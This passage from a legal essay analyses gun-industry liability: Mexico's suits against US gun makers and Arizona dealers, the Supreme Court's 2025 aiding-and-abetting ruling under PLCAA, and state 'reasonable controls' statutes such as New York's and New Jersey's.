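Mexico alleged that these companies' guns made up more than 68% of those smuggled from the United States, or between 342,000 and 597,000 a year, and earned the companies over $170 million. That is roughly $285 to $500 a gun, a believable wholesale price. The number of guns is much less certain. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* (2025) cites a Mexican government estimate of 200,000 smuggled guns a year from all makers, and a later American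 estimate of 250,000 to a million.

### What Mexico accused the makers of

Mexico mainly accused the makers of supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law. It alleged that a small minority of shops made most of the sales to traffickers, often through straw purchasers or without background checks, and that the makers knew which shops these were but kept supplying them because the business was profitable. As evidence, Mexico cited ATF's tracing data and a 2010 newspaper article that named twelve dealers.

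Mexico also complained that the makers imposed no controls on distribution. It said they could have forbidden dealers to sell guns in bulk to one customer, or to sell from their homes or at gun shows, and could have monitored the dealers' sales. These proposals closely resemble those of the plaintiffs' witnesses in *Hamilton*. Smith & Wesson had promised some similar restrictions in its 2000 agreement with the federal government.

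Finally, Mexico accused the makers of designing and marketing guns to appeal to the drug cartels. It cited military-style rifles, advertisements with phrases such as "battle proven", and Barrett's .50 caliber sniper rifle, which cartels have used against the police and the army. It said criminals could easily remove the guns' serial numbers. Colt sold pistols called "El Jefe" and "El Grito", and one with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata and a slogan that it is better to die on one's feet than to live on one's knees.

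### Dismissal in Boston and reversal on appeal

The trial judge, Dennis Saylor, dismissed the suit on September 30, 2022, holding that PLCAA barred most of it. He dismissed two claims under the consumer-protection laws of Connecticut and Massachusetts for other reasons, and Mexico did not appeal those rulings. Mexico thus gave up the kind of argument that had worked for the Sandy Hook families, that a gun maker's own marketing violated a statute.

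That left Mexico with a less direct way to qualify for the predicate exception. Under federal law, anyone who aids and abets a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. A gun maker that aids and abets a dealer's illegal sale to a straw purchaser has therefore also violated a gun statute. Mexico's whole case now depended on whether the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

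Mexico first argued that PLCAA did not cover a foreign government's suit over harm suffered abroad, since courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States. The First Circuit rejected this argument on January 22, 2024, reasoning that PLCAA regulates which suits people may bring in American courts and that Mexico had brought its suit in one.

But the First Circuit agreed with Mexico about the predicate exception and revived the case. It held that Mexico had plausibly alleged both aiding and abetting and proximate cause. In a passage that Just Security quotes, the judges imagined a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer standing together at the border. The manufacturer hands over ten guns, which the distributor and dealer pass on to ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel agents. The manufacturer then adjusts its advertising to suit the cartel and hands over more guns.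 The judges thought this "fairly analogous" to what Mexico had alleged.

Few people would call that manufacturer innocent, but the thought experiment assumes that he sees his customers and knows who they are. The most disputed point in the case was whether the real manufacturers had any such knowledge.

In August 2024, while the makers were appealing, Saylor dismissed the claims against all the companies except Smith & Wesson and Witmer, because the others' harm to Mexico had too little connection with Massachusetts. Mexico News Daily's *US judge dismisses majority of Mexico's claims in suit against gun manufacturers* reports that Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation welcomed the decision as a rejection of "obvious forum-shopping". Two months later the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

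### What makes someone an accomplice?

On June 5, 2025, all nine justices ruled for the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Writing for the Court, Kagan (2025) began by explaining that an accomplice must take an affirmative act to further the crime and must intend to help bring it about.

For the second requirement she relied on Learned Hand, the judge who devised the formula for reasonable care in *Carroll Towing*. Hand wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The defendant in that case, Peoni, was an upstream supplier of counterfeit bills. He sold them to a buyer, who resold them to someone else, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the last man possess them. Hand's court overturned the conviction because Peoni, though he knew the bills might well be resold, had no interest in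 what happened to them once his buyer had paid.

This is far more demanding than negligence. A careless supplier can be liable even if it hoped nobody would get hurt, whereas an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, at least in the sense of acting in order to help it along.

Kagan then added three principles from earlier cases. First, an accomplice usually helps with a particular crime. A plaintiff who instead accuses someone of assisting a whole category of crimes must show help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Without this rule, a plaintiff who could not prove that a company had assisted any one illegal sale might do better by accusing it of assisting thousands.

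Second, failing to prevent a crime seldom counts as aiding it unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. A night watchman paid to guard a warehouse might be an accomplice if he agrees to look away while thieves empty it, but a neighbor who watches from a window and doesn't call the police is not. This is again the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance. A legislature can still create the missing duty, as New York has tried to do by requiring gun companies to adopt reasonable controls.

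Third, ordinary business that occasionally happens to help criminals is unlikely to make the seller an accomplice, even if the seller knows that some customers will misuse the product. Kagan again cited Hand, who had ruled that merchants did not join a conspiracy merely by selling sugar and other supplies that they knew would go to illegal distillers. To be liable, a merchant must also promote the crime.

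### Dr. Tate's morphine

Kagan used two of the Court's cases to show when a company is liable for aiding its customers' crimes. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the defendant was a mail-order pharmacy that sold to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was illegally distributing narcotics.

The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Direct Sales sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. In weight, the average doctor used

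400 × ¼ = 100 grains a year

and Tate bought at least

5,000 × ½ × 12 = 30,000 grains a year

or about two kilograms. That is 300 times as much as an average doctor needed, and in months when he bought 6,000 tablets he was buying at 360 times the average rate. No one at the pharmacy could reasonably have thought that he was giving it all to his patients.

The Court relied on more than the quantity. Direct Sales gave Tate special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods to get him to buy more. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had also warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction because Direct Sales had gone beyond knowing about Tate's business and had joined "both mind and hand with him".

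In the 1943 opinion, the justices also gave weight to the kind of product. They compared hunting rifles, which have an ordinary lawful market, with machine guns, whose private buyers were mostly gangsters, and thought morphine outside medical channels was more like the machine guns. A seller has more reason to question a large order for a tightly restricted drug than one for sugar, which the seller can plausibly assume is innocent.

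### The social-media companies that stood back

Twitter won the 2023 case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*. An ISIS gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that lets victims of terrorism sue those who aid and abet it. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but failed to find and remove those users.

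The Court ordered the suit dismissed. The companies had treated ISIS supporters exactly as they treated more than a billion other users, at arm's length and with little interest in who they were. They had not encouraged or advised the group. At most, they had opened their platforms to everyone and then "stood back and watched". Kagan stressed that the companies were not accomplices even if they could have taken steps to reduce the crimes.

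The two cases differ in several ways at once, so many situations that fall between them remain unsettled. Suppose Direct Sales had received the official warning and kept filling Tate's huge orders, but had offered him no discounts and never pressed him to buy. It would have known much more than Twitter did about a particular criminal customer, but done nothing special for him. Kagan's opinion suggests that she would hesitate to call that aiding and abetting.

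### Two levels down from the maker

Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold illegally to Mexican traffickers and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that a maker helped a dealer make. It accused all the makers of helping unnamed dealers commit many crimes, so it had to meet the higher standard for general accusations.

The claim about supplying crooked dealers failed for two reasons, the first of them legal. Kagan doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as to everyone else could ever be enough for liability, because Direct Sales had actively encouraged Tate's purchases. Mexico's lawyers had hurt their case on this point by repeatedly saying, presumably as a criticism, that the makers sold to everyone and treated honest and crooked dealers alike, which made the makers look more like Twitter.

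The second reason was factual. The makers sold only to distributors, who chose the dealers, and Mexico had never disputed that the distributors were independent. Mexico therefore needed to give some reason to believe that the makers paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down", and it gave none. It had sued one distributor but had said almost nothing about that company's business and nothing about which dealers it supplied.

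Mexico also had not named the crooked dealers whose crimes the makers had allegedly assisted. The newspaper article did little to identify them, because its reporters had explained that the twelve dealers might be on the list simply because they sold many guns or were near the border.

The tracing data was also weaker evidence than it appears. A maker that answers a trace request learns that one of its guns has turned up in an investigation, but not which shop sold the gun unless the maker asks. According to Kagan, Mexico acknowledged that the authorities only sporadically told upstream companies which dealers had sold the guns found in Mexico.

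Mexico might have filled some of this gap with evidence that gun makers still police their retailers' prices, as Robert Hass described in *Hamilton*. Such evidence would suggest that makers can monitor the shops they supply through distributors when money is at stake. It would not show that any maker knew which shops were selling to traffickers, or resolve Kagan's doubt about whether mere knowledge is enough.

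In its claim about distribution controls, Mexico complained that the makers had failed to stop independent shops from breaking the law. Kagan regarded this as nonfeasance, a failure to act. She accepted that a responsible maker might well ban bulk sales or monitor its dealers. But federal law allowed bulk sales and sales from homes, and it already regulated the industry heavily. A maker did not become an accomplice to the dealers' crimes by declining to add its own rules.

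Designing and advertising guns are acts, so the difficulty here was intent. The AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the United States, and most of its buyers are not cartel members. Pistols with Spanish names might appeal to cartel members, but also, as the makers said, to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". No federal law required serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Each of these decisions had an obvious lawful explanation, and Mexico had given no facts that made the criminal explanation more likely. An internal memo recommending a Zapata pistol because traffickers liked such pistols would have been evidence of intent, but a plaintiff rarely has such a document before suing.

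Kagan also thought that a ruling for Mexico would defeat PLCAA's purpose. If a general accusation of supplying rogue dealers satisfied the exception, cities could have brought back almost any of their old suits, because some dealers always break the law and makers always know it.

### What the Court left undecided

Smith & Wesson and the other makers had asked the Court whether they had aided and abetted trafficking, and whether making and selling guns in the United States was the proximate cause of Mexico's injuries. Kagan answered the first question in the makers' favor, so she did not need to reach the second.

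That question would have been difficult. A distributor, a dealer, a straw purchaser, a smuggler and a gunman stood between the factory and Mexico's treasury, and at least three of them were committing crimes. Much of Mexico's loss was also indirect, because the government was paying for injuries to other people. Connecticut's highest court had rejected Bridgeport's suit largely for that reason. In Mexico's favor, it was predictable that smuggled guns would reach cartels and that cartels would shoot people. The First Circuit had ruled for Mexico on this question, and the Supreme Court reversed the judgment without saying that this part of the First Circuit's reasoning was wrong.

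The Court also did not decide whether the makers had been negligent. Most of Mexico's claims were for negligence, and Mexico argued aiding and abetting only because PLCAA would otherwise have barred the suit. In a negligence suit against a company that PLCAA does not protect, the plaintiff would not have to show that the company wanted anyone to break the law.

Some of what Kagan accepted would help such a plaintiff. She found it plausible that the makers knew some dealers routinely broke the law, and that they could do more to identify those dealers and cut off their guns. Those allegations describe a known danger and an available precaution, which are most of what a plaintiff must prove to show breach. She also called the makers' conduct a "lesser wrong" than aiding and abetting.

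But negligence requires a duty as well as a breach, and the New York Court of Appeals found no duty in *Hamilton* on rather similar evidence. So without PLCAA, Mexico might have got further in some states and lost just as early in others. The Supreme Court did not indicate which result is right, since negligence is a matter of state law.

The justices also did not settle the older dispute about which statutes are "applicable" to gun sales. Everyone agreed that the laws against straw purchases and sales to prohibited buyers qualified. The Court did not need to decide whether a general consumer-protection law does too. The Connecticut ruling in favor of the Sandy Hook families still stands.

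### Two justices on the meaning of "violation"

Justices Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately. Thomas suggested that an allegation of a violation might never be enough for the predicate exception, because the act at least arguably requires that a court or other tribunal has already found the company guilty or liable. Otherwise a company might have to defend itself against a criminal accusation in a civil trial, without a criminal defendant's protections, and perhaps after prosecutors had reviewed the evidence and decided not to charge it. He thought this would raise serious constitutional questions.

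If other justices adopted this view, the exception would become very narrow. The wounded Milwaukee officers could not have used it against Badger Guns unless someone had first won a case against the shop over the same sale. Victims would depend on prosecutors, who have limited time and may prefer to pursue the trafficker.

The text of PLCAA also weighs somewhat against Thomas's view. Another of its exceptions applies only to a seller with a conviction, which suggests that Congress stated the requirement when it wanted an earlier finding of guilt. The predicate exception refers only to a company that "knowingly violated" a statute. Civil courts also sometimes decide whether a defendant committed a crime, for instance when a plaintiff sues under the federal racketeering law. No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and he presented his view as a question for later cases.

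Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's case was its failure to identify specific violations of a statute. Mexico objected to industry-wide practices that were lawful in themselves and blamed them for unspecified crimes by unspecified dealers. In her reading, Congress passed PLCAA so that elected legislatures, not courts, would decide what gun companies must do. The predicate exception fits this purpose because it allows liability only for breaking a duty that a legislature has imposed.

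Jackson's reasoning could leave the industry open to liability under new state laws. In her view, the trouble with Mexico's suit was that legislatures had not forbidden bulk sales or required makers to monitor dealers. A state legislature could do both. A maker that knowingly ignored such a law would itself have violated a statute, so a plaintiff would not need to prove that it was an accomplice to someone else's violation. Jackson did not say that any particular state law would qualify, but she described PLCAA as preserving the power of "both state and federal" political branches.

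### Did the Court ask too much?

Noel Francisco, who argued the case for the gun makers, told Fortune (2025) that his clients were "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product", much less for criminals smuggling it to cartels. This describes the result accurately but goes a little further than the opinion, in which Kagan expressly left open suits against a maker that had aided and abetted a violation.

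In the Federalist Society's commentary *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a supporter of the ruling welcomes it as a vindication of PLCAA but concedes that it leaves many possibilities open. The critic in Just Security, who had signed a brief supporting Mexico, reads the ruling in much the same way and finds it encouraging. In the critic's view, the Court refused to give gun companies blanket immunity and showed future plaintiffs what they would have to allege.

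The same critic calls the burden on Mexico "arguably quite high" for such an early stage. A plaintiff at this point has to make its claims plausible, not prove them. It has not yet had a chance to demand the maker's files, which hold the best evidence of what the maker knows about a shop. Congress has also restricted the release of ATF's trace data, so outsiders struggle to learn which shops supplied the guns.

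This objection has some force when it comes to what the makers knew. It is a weaker excuse for not naming any dealers, because American prosecutors regularly charge traffickers, and the court papers often show where the traffickers bought their guns. Mexico had shown that dealers could be identified when it named them in a suit it filed in October 2022. Even with those names, Mexico would still have had to explain how the makers knew about the shops and what the makers had done to help them.

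A deeper criticism is that the opinion rewards companies for not investigating their dealers. A maker that finds a crooked dealer and keeps supplying it looks worse than a competitor that never checked. The criticism is fair, but the problem comes from using accomplice law to regulate carelessness. Accomplice liability depends on intent, and someone who has avoided learning about a crime can hardly intend it. A negligence claim can rest on what the company should have found out, but PLCAA prevents most plaintiffs from bringing one.

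### The Arizona dealers

Mexico's second suit avoids most of these problems because the defendants are the shops themselves. On October 10, 2022, ten days after Saylor dismissed the case against the makers, Mexico sued five Arizona dealers in federal court in Tucson. Its complaint, *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Diamondback Shooting Sports, Inc* (2022), describes particular sales by each dealer.

| Dealer | City | Some of the sales that Mexico alleged |
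|---|---|---|
| Ammo A-Z | Phoenix | 15 pistols that went to two traffickers arrested in September 2019 |
| Diamondback Shooting Sports | Tucson | 3 pistols, a rifle and 60 magazines that went to the same two men; 3 rifles to a group of 11 people indicted in 2022 |
| SnG Tactical | Tucson | 4 pistols that went to the two men; 11 rifles and a pistol to the group of 11; 6 pistols and 3 rifles to a cartel buyer in early 2022 |
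| The Hub | Tucson | 5 rifles to the group of 11 |
| Sprague's Sports | Yuma | 8 guns to four people within six months of 2018; almost two dozen to another trafficker, in 15 transactions |

Mexico also alleges that Diamondback sold thousands of rounds of ammunition to two people in 2019, and that customs officers caught them trying to take it into Mexico the same day (KAWC, 2025).

These are the kinds of details that Kagan found missing from the case against the makers. The legal theory is also simpler, because a dealer that knowingly sells to a straw purchaser breaks the law directly, and Mexico doesn't have to prove that the dealer was another seller's accomplice. Unlike anyone at the factory, a clerk at Sprague's met the buyers and could have noticed a man who came in every week for more guns.

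The evidence still falls short of proof. The arrests and indictments Mexico cites were of buyers, and the dealers can say the buyers lied to them. Traffickers also seem to have bought from several dealers. The listed dealers sold 23 of the 40 or more guns moved by the two men arrested in 2019, and 20 of the more than 50 moved by the group indicted in 2022. The Hub's sale of five rifles, or Diamondback's of three, might not have alarmed a clerk who didn't know about the other purchases. But fifteen transactions with one customer are much harder to explain innocently.

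On March 25, 2024, Judge Rosemary Márquez denied most of the dealers' request to dismiss the case. *Mexico's Lawsuit Against Arizona Gun Dealers Can Proceed, US Judge Rules* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that she found Mexico had plausibly alleged claims outside PLCAA's protection, including that the dealers had harmed Mexico by violating gun laws. According to the IELR Blog (2024), she allowed the claims of negligence, gross negligence, negligent entrustment and unjust enrichment, and the demand for punitive damages. She dismissed the claims of public nuisance, racketeering and consumer fraud.

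Mexico is pursuing ordinary negligence claims against gun sellers, nineteen years after Congress tried to end most such suits. It will have to prove that the dealers' carelessness or crimes caused measurable losses in Mexico. That may be hard, since even several hundred guns from five shops would be a tiny fraction of those that cross the border each year. If Thomas's reading of "violation" prevailed, the dealers could also argue that no court had found them guilty of a violation.

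Mexico may care more about the court order it has requested than about the money. It wants the court to appoint monitors with power over the dealers' sales practices for at least ten years. New York City got a similar arrangement when it settled with out-of-state dealers, and the results were apparently good.

In January 2025 the dealers tried to pause the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on the suit against the makers, but Márquez refused, Ingram (2025) reported in the *Tucson Sentinel*. By the time the Court ruled that June, the two sides were in discovery, the stage at which each can demand documents and testimony from the other. Vanguardia's *Está en fase de pruebas demanda contra armerías de EU por tráfico* (2026), citing Mexico's foreign ministry, reported on July 9 that the suit was still in its evidence phase.

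## New York's law requiring reasonable controls

Mexico could accuse the Arizona dealers of breaking particular laws, because federal law forbids shops from selling to straw purchasers. Makers had no comparable duty to control where their guns went, and in *Hamilton* New York's highest court had refused to create one. The state legislature created one in July 2021, through sections 898-a to 898-e of the General Business Law. A maker that does nothing to keep its guns from traffickers may now be violating a statute.

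### What the statute requires

The law applies to every "gun industry member", meaning anyone who makes, sells, distributes, imports or markets guns, ammunition, magazines or accessories. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), a budget act from May 2026, extended it to gun parts and to digital files for printing guns.

The New York State Senate's *Section 898-B* (2021) gives the original wording of these companies' two duties. One is a duty not to endanger the public. A company breaches it if, by conduct "either unlawful in itself or unreasonable under all the circumstances", it knowingly or recklessly creates, maintains or contributes to a condition in New York that endangers public safety or health. The legislature took most of this language from the criminal nuisance statute that New York City had relied on unsuccessfully in its suit against Beretta. It added the words "contribute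 to", which matter in gun cases because no single maker creates a city's supply of illegal guns, so each could otherwise blame the rest.

"Knowingly" and "recklessly" have the same meanings as in the state's criminal code. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it, in a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A gun maker may well be reckless if it keeps supplying a shop after reading three letters from police about it, but not if it has never heard anything bad about the shop.

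The other duty is to "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent the company's products from being sold, marketed, possessed or used unlawfully in New York. The statute mentions no state of mind for this duty. The New York State Senate's *Section 898-A* (2026) defines reasonable controls to include screening, security and inventory practices that prevent theft and sales to straw purchasers, traffickers, people whom the law bars from having guns, and people at risk of injuring themselves or others. Companies must also prevent false advertising and deceptive practices. A later amendment requires reasonable steps against pistol converters, small devices that turn a semiautomatic pistol into a machine gun.

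Most of these are goals rather than specific measures. A shop can work out which measures they imply, such as locked cases, regular stock counts and clerks who know the signs of a straw purchase. It is harder to tell what they require of a maker that sells to a distributor and never deals with the shop.

An earlier draft of New York's law would have explicitly obliged gun makers to require reasonable controls of their distributors and retailers, and to take steps to see that those businesses adopted them. The enacted text leaves this out. A maker can argue that the legislators considered a duty to supervise dealers and rejected it. The state can answer that legislators drop clauses for many reasons, and that the duty to prevent sales to traffickers is broad enough without this one. The state's answer is convincing when a maker keeps supplying a shop it knows to be crooked, because stopping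 the shipments is a control over the maker's own sales. It is less convincing as a reason to make every maker inspect every shop.

### Who may sue, and for how much

A breach of either duty that harms the public is a public nuisance, even if the company meant no harm. The state attorney general and city lawyers can sue for damages, restitution and a court order. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 898-E*, any person, company or association "that has been damaged" as a result can also sue. That language might have helped the NAACP, which lost in 2003 because it could not show a special injury, but it would still have had to prove damage.

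The 2026 amendments also added a civil penalty of $5,000 for each product that a company unlawfully sells, distributes or markets in the state (New York State Senate, *Section 898-D*, 2026). That is probably at least ten times what a maker earns from selling a typical pistol to a wholesaler. The total could depend on which sales courts count as unlawful. Suppose a maker with inadequate controls ships 10,000 pistols into New York and twenty of them go to straw purchasers. The penalty is $100,000 if only those twenty sales were unlawful, but $50 million if the lack of controls made every sale unlawful.

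### How the law is meant to satisfy PLCAA

The law's sponsor wrote that it was meant to serve as a predicate statute under PLCAA. The law expressly regulates guns, and the Second Circuit had accepted in New York City's case that this was enough for a statute to qualify.

The statute also avoids the problem that defeated Mexico's suit. A gun maker violates the statute by its own failure to use reasonable controls, so the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was a dealer's accomplice. Imposing this duty by statute fits Justice Jackson's view that legislatures, rather than courts, should set gun companies' duties.

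But the state statute and the federal exception do not match exactly.

| | Duty not to endanger the public | Duty to use reasonable controls | PLCAA's predicate exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | None stated | Knowing violation |
| Connection with the harm | Company contributes to a dangerous condition, and the public suffers harm | Public suffers harm as a result | Violation was a proximate cause |

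A suit over a shooting therefore has to satisfy both laws. A victim who proves only that a maker was reckless may have a good claim under New York's statute and still lose because of PLCAA.

Some suits by the state may not need the exception. PLCAA bars claims for penalties as well as damages, but only if they result from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026) points out that governments can often seek remedies under consumer-protection laws without relying on any shooting. New York could perhaps argue that a penalty for an unlawful sale doesn't rely on a shooting either.

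### The industry's challenge

In December 2021 the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF) and fourteen companies sued the attorney general, Letitia James, to stop her from enforcing the law. The companies included Smith & Wesson, Glock, Beretta, Sturm Ruger and Sprague's Sports, one of the Arizona shops that Mexico later sued. A trial judge dismissed their case in May 2022. Three appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on July 10, 2025, five weeks after the Supreme Court ruled against Mexico.

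The companies had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the statute itself rather than its use in a particular case. To win, they had to show that the law could never be validly applied to anyone. Judge Eunice Lee explained in the Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) that this is the hardest kind of challenge to win. The ruling therefore permits some suits under the statute and leaves the limits to later cases.

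The main dispute was over preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The companies argued that the predicate exception covers only laws that require or forbid specific conduct, like the two examples in PLCAA about false records and sales to prohibited buyers. They said that including a general duty to be reasonable would make the exception so broad that it would eliminate the immunity. Lee replied that Congress had introduced its examples with the word "including", which normally means a list is incomplete. She also relied on the Second Circuit's 2008 decision in New York City's case.

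The companies also pointed to the mismatch between the two laws over knowledge and proximate cause. Lee answered with the example of a gun company that knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to someone barred from having one, who then shoots somebody. If the failure proximately caused the shooting, the victim's suit would satisfy both laws. One such case was enough to defeat a facial challenge. Lee declined to say what should happen to a plaintiff who could not prove knowledge or proximate cause.

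The companies argued that the law was too vague because New York's courts had held that gun makers had no duty to control what third parties did with their guns, which left no case law to show a maker what reasonable control meant. The judges were not persuaded, because legislatures use the word "reasonable" in many statutes and this one gives examples. That is a good answer for the law as a whole, but it would be less helpful to a maker deciding how many of its dealers to audit.

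The remaining argument concerned interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not favor its own businesses, burden interstate trade excessively or control business that takes place entirely outside its borders. The statute originally used PLCAA's definition of a gun product, which covers only goods that have crossed state or national borders. The companies said this favored guns that never left New York. The legislature deleted that definition in 2024, which resolved the complaint. The judges also saw no New York business that the law favored and no evidence of an excessive burden.

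The judges were more cautious about conduct in other states. All the companies in the suit shipped guns or ammunition directly into New York, so the law could plainly apply to them. They left open the case of a company that does no business in New York. That case matters because most of New York's crime guns came from other states, at least in the 1990s figures that the *Hamilton* plaintiffs used. Suppose a maker in Georgia supplies a Georgia shop, and a trafficker buys pistols there and drives them to Brooklyn. The maker may have contributed to a dangerous condition in New York, but a penalty would in effect regulate how it sells guns in Georgia.

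### A reluctant third vote

Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but plainly disliked the statute. He wrote that Congress had closed a door and did not intend the states to "jimmy a window". He also quoted Andrew Cuomo, the governor who signed the law, promising that it would "right the wrong" done by PLCAA. Lee had thought the motives of state officials irrelevant because the judges had to compare the text of the state law with that of PLCAA.

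Jacobs felt bound by the 2008 decision. Otherwise, he would have limited the exception to laws that resemble Congress's two examples and give companies enough notice to comply with confidence. He feared that a broader exception could destroy the industry through legal costs and trouble getting insurance or raising capital.

He also expected PLCAA to limit the statute in practice. In his view, a plaintiff will have to allege both a knowing violation and proximate cause, even though New York's text does not require both, and judges should promptly dismiss suits that lack either. He thought suits based on recklessness will fail too if recklessness under New York law turns out to require less than knowledge under federal law. Lee's opinion does not go that far, but nothing in it would prevent a later court from agreeing with him.

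The industry asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. New York's lawyers replied in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that PLCAA's exception "in plain terms" covers the statute. On June 15, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case. Governor Kathy Hochul called this "a massive victory" (Stempel, 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits against gun industry*). The refusal leaves the Second Circuit's decision in place but, like the one in Remington's case, is not a ruling on the merits. The justices could still consider the same question in another case.

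Stempel also quotes an NSSF spokesman who compared the law to blaming Anheuser-Busch and Ford for drunk driving. The comparison fits gun makers better than dealers, because New York lets victims of a drunk driver sue a bar that unlawfully served the driver when he was visibly drunk, but does not hold the brewer liable for the crash.

### New Jersey's law and the right to challenge it

New Jersey enacted a similar law in July 2022. It requires gun companies to "establish, implement, and enforce reasonable controls" over making, selling, distributing, importing and marketing their products. Only the state can sue under it.

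NSSF challenged the law that November, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, ended the case in August 2023. The state had not yet tried to enforce the law, and the judges wrote that NSSF had "jumped the gun", AP (2023) reported. In December 2024, New Jersey sued several companies, including Glock, an NSSF member. When NSSF challenged the law again, a trial judge accepted that it had standing but declined to consider the merits, because federal courts generally should not interfere with certain state cases already under way.

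On September 8, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision. Janoski (2026), in *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*, explains that the rule against interfering did not apply because New Jersey had sued NSSF's members, not NSSF itself. The judges allowed the challenge to go ahead and sent the case back to the trial court, without deciding whether the law is constitutional or whether PLCAA overrides it.

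At the hearing in June, the Third Circuit judges asked New Jersey what "unreasonable" conduct its law forbids, according to Woolston (2026), in *3rd Circ. Asks NJ To Define 'Unreasonable' Gunmaker Conduct*. The question was a hint of trouble for the state, but it is weak evidence of how the judges would rule, because judges often press a lawyer whose side they later take. If the Third Circuit struck down the law, its disagreement with the Second Circuit would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to take up the issue.

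### Eleven states and a few suits

Everytown Research's *Which states have expanded legal accountability for the gun industry?* lists eleven states with such laws: New York, New Jersey, Delaware, California, Washington, Hawaii, Illinois, Colorado, Maryland, Connecticut and Virginia. Connecticut passed its law in 2025 and Virginia in 2026.

Everytown Law notes that these laws typically require gun makers to ensure that the dealers they supply take reasonable precautions, a requirement close to the clause New York left out. Private victims can sue under Virginia's statute, but not under New Jersey's or Maryland's. Giffords' *Immunity Statutes in Virginia* lists straw purchases, theft and pistol converters among the things that companies in Virginia must guard against.

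Plaintiffs have so far brought few suits under these laws. In June 2022 New York's attorney general sued ten companies for selling parts from which customers could build untraceable "ghost guns" at home. One of them, Indie Guns of Florida, did not properly defend itself, and in 2024 a federal judge entered a default judgment of $7.8 million against it. That judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a well-funded maker contested the case.

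Survivors of a racist massacre at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 have also used New York's law. The gunman had bought a rifle with a lock that was meant to make it legal in New York by preventing the use of detachable magazines. He removed the lock and used thirty-round magazines. In a suit against Mean Arms, which made the lock, and other defendants, a state appeals court held that the lock was a component part, not an accessory. PLCAA therefore covered it, and the plaintiffs needed an exception of the kind that New York's law was designed to supply. Mean Arms later agreed to pay $1.75 million and stop selling the lock in New York, but the settlement, like Remington's, does not establish liability.

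New Jersey's suits range from a simple claim of carelessness to a much more ambitious one. The state accused a shop in Montville of failing to secure a stack of guns, which thieves then took. Reasonable controls are obviously meant to prevent theft, and the shop could have secured the guns cheaply. The state also sued Glock, alleging that criminals can too easily convert its pistols into automatic weapons. That complaint is more about design than distribution, and a jury could decide that the only reasonable control was to stop selling the pistol in its existing form.

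Glock announced in October 2025 that it would replace most of its pistols with versions meant to resist conversion. California had just banned the sale of easily convertible pistols, so it is hard to say how much the suits contributed to the change.

### Does a written duty answer Congress's objection?

The industry's lawyers told the Second Circuit that Congress did not pass PLCAA so that states could put the old nuisance theories into a statute. They have a point that suits under such a statute could closely resemble the earlier ones. A jury in a case under New York's law may hear that a maker should have cut off certain dealers or limited bulk sales, and then decide whether its failure to do so was unreasonable, much as the jury in *Hamilton* did.

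The reply is that Congress objected to courts creating liability without legislative approval. In its findings, Congress complained of liability that had never been contemplated "by Congress, or by the legislatures of the several States". New York's legislature has now considered the matter and voted for liability, and voters who dislike that decision can replace the legislators. The statute also differs from the California code in *Ileto*, which only restated the general law of negligence for everyone, because it specifically requires gun companies to control their distribution.

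The law professor Turley (2026) argues in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded* that the Supreme Court has since closed this route. He reads its decision in Mexico's case as limiting the predicate exception to companies that took part in a violation and wanted it to succeed. But Kagan was describing what makes a company an accomplice. The exception itself requires only a knowing violation, which a company can commit without wanting anyone to be shot.

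A better criticism is that New York's legislature imposed a duty but left judges and juries to decide most of what it requires. Before a trial, a maker cannot be sure whether it should audit its dealers every year, or whether it should drop a shop after ten traced guns or after fifty. The kind of jury that worried Congress would still decide what was reasonable. The legislature could have reduced the problem by listing specific measures, as Smith & Wesson's code for dealers did in 2000.

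How serious this is depends largely on what it means to violate a duty of reasonableness "knowingly". It might be enough that the maker knew the facts, such as that it audited its dealers only once every five years. A jury could later decide that this was too seldom, and the maker would lose its immunity even though it had honestly thought its controls adequate. That would come close to allowing ordinary negligence suits again. Or the maker might have to know that its controls were inadequate, which few plaintiffs could prove without a police warning, an internal memo or a dealer's criminal conviction. A maker that kept shipping after such a warning would still be liable, which is roughly the claim New York's highest court left open in *Hamilton*.

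## Ukrainian civilians against Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel

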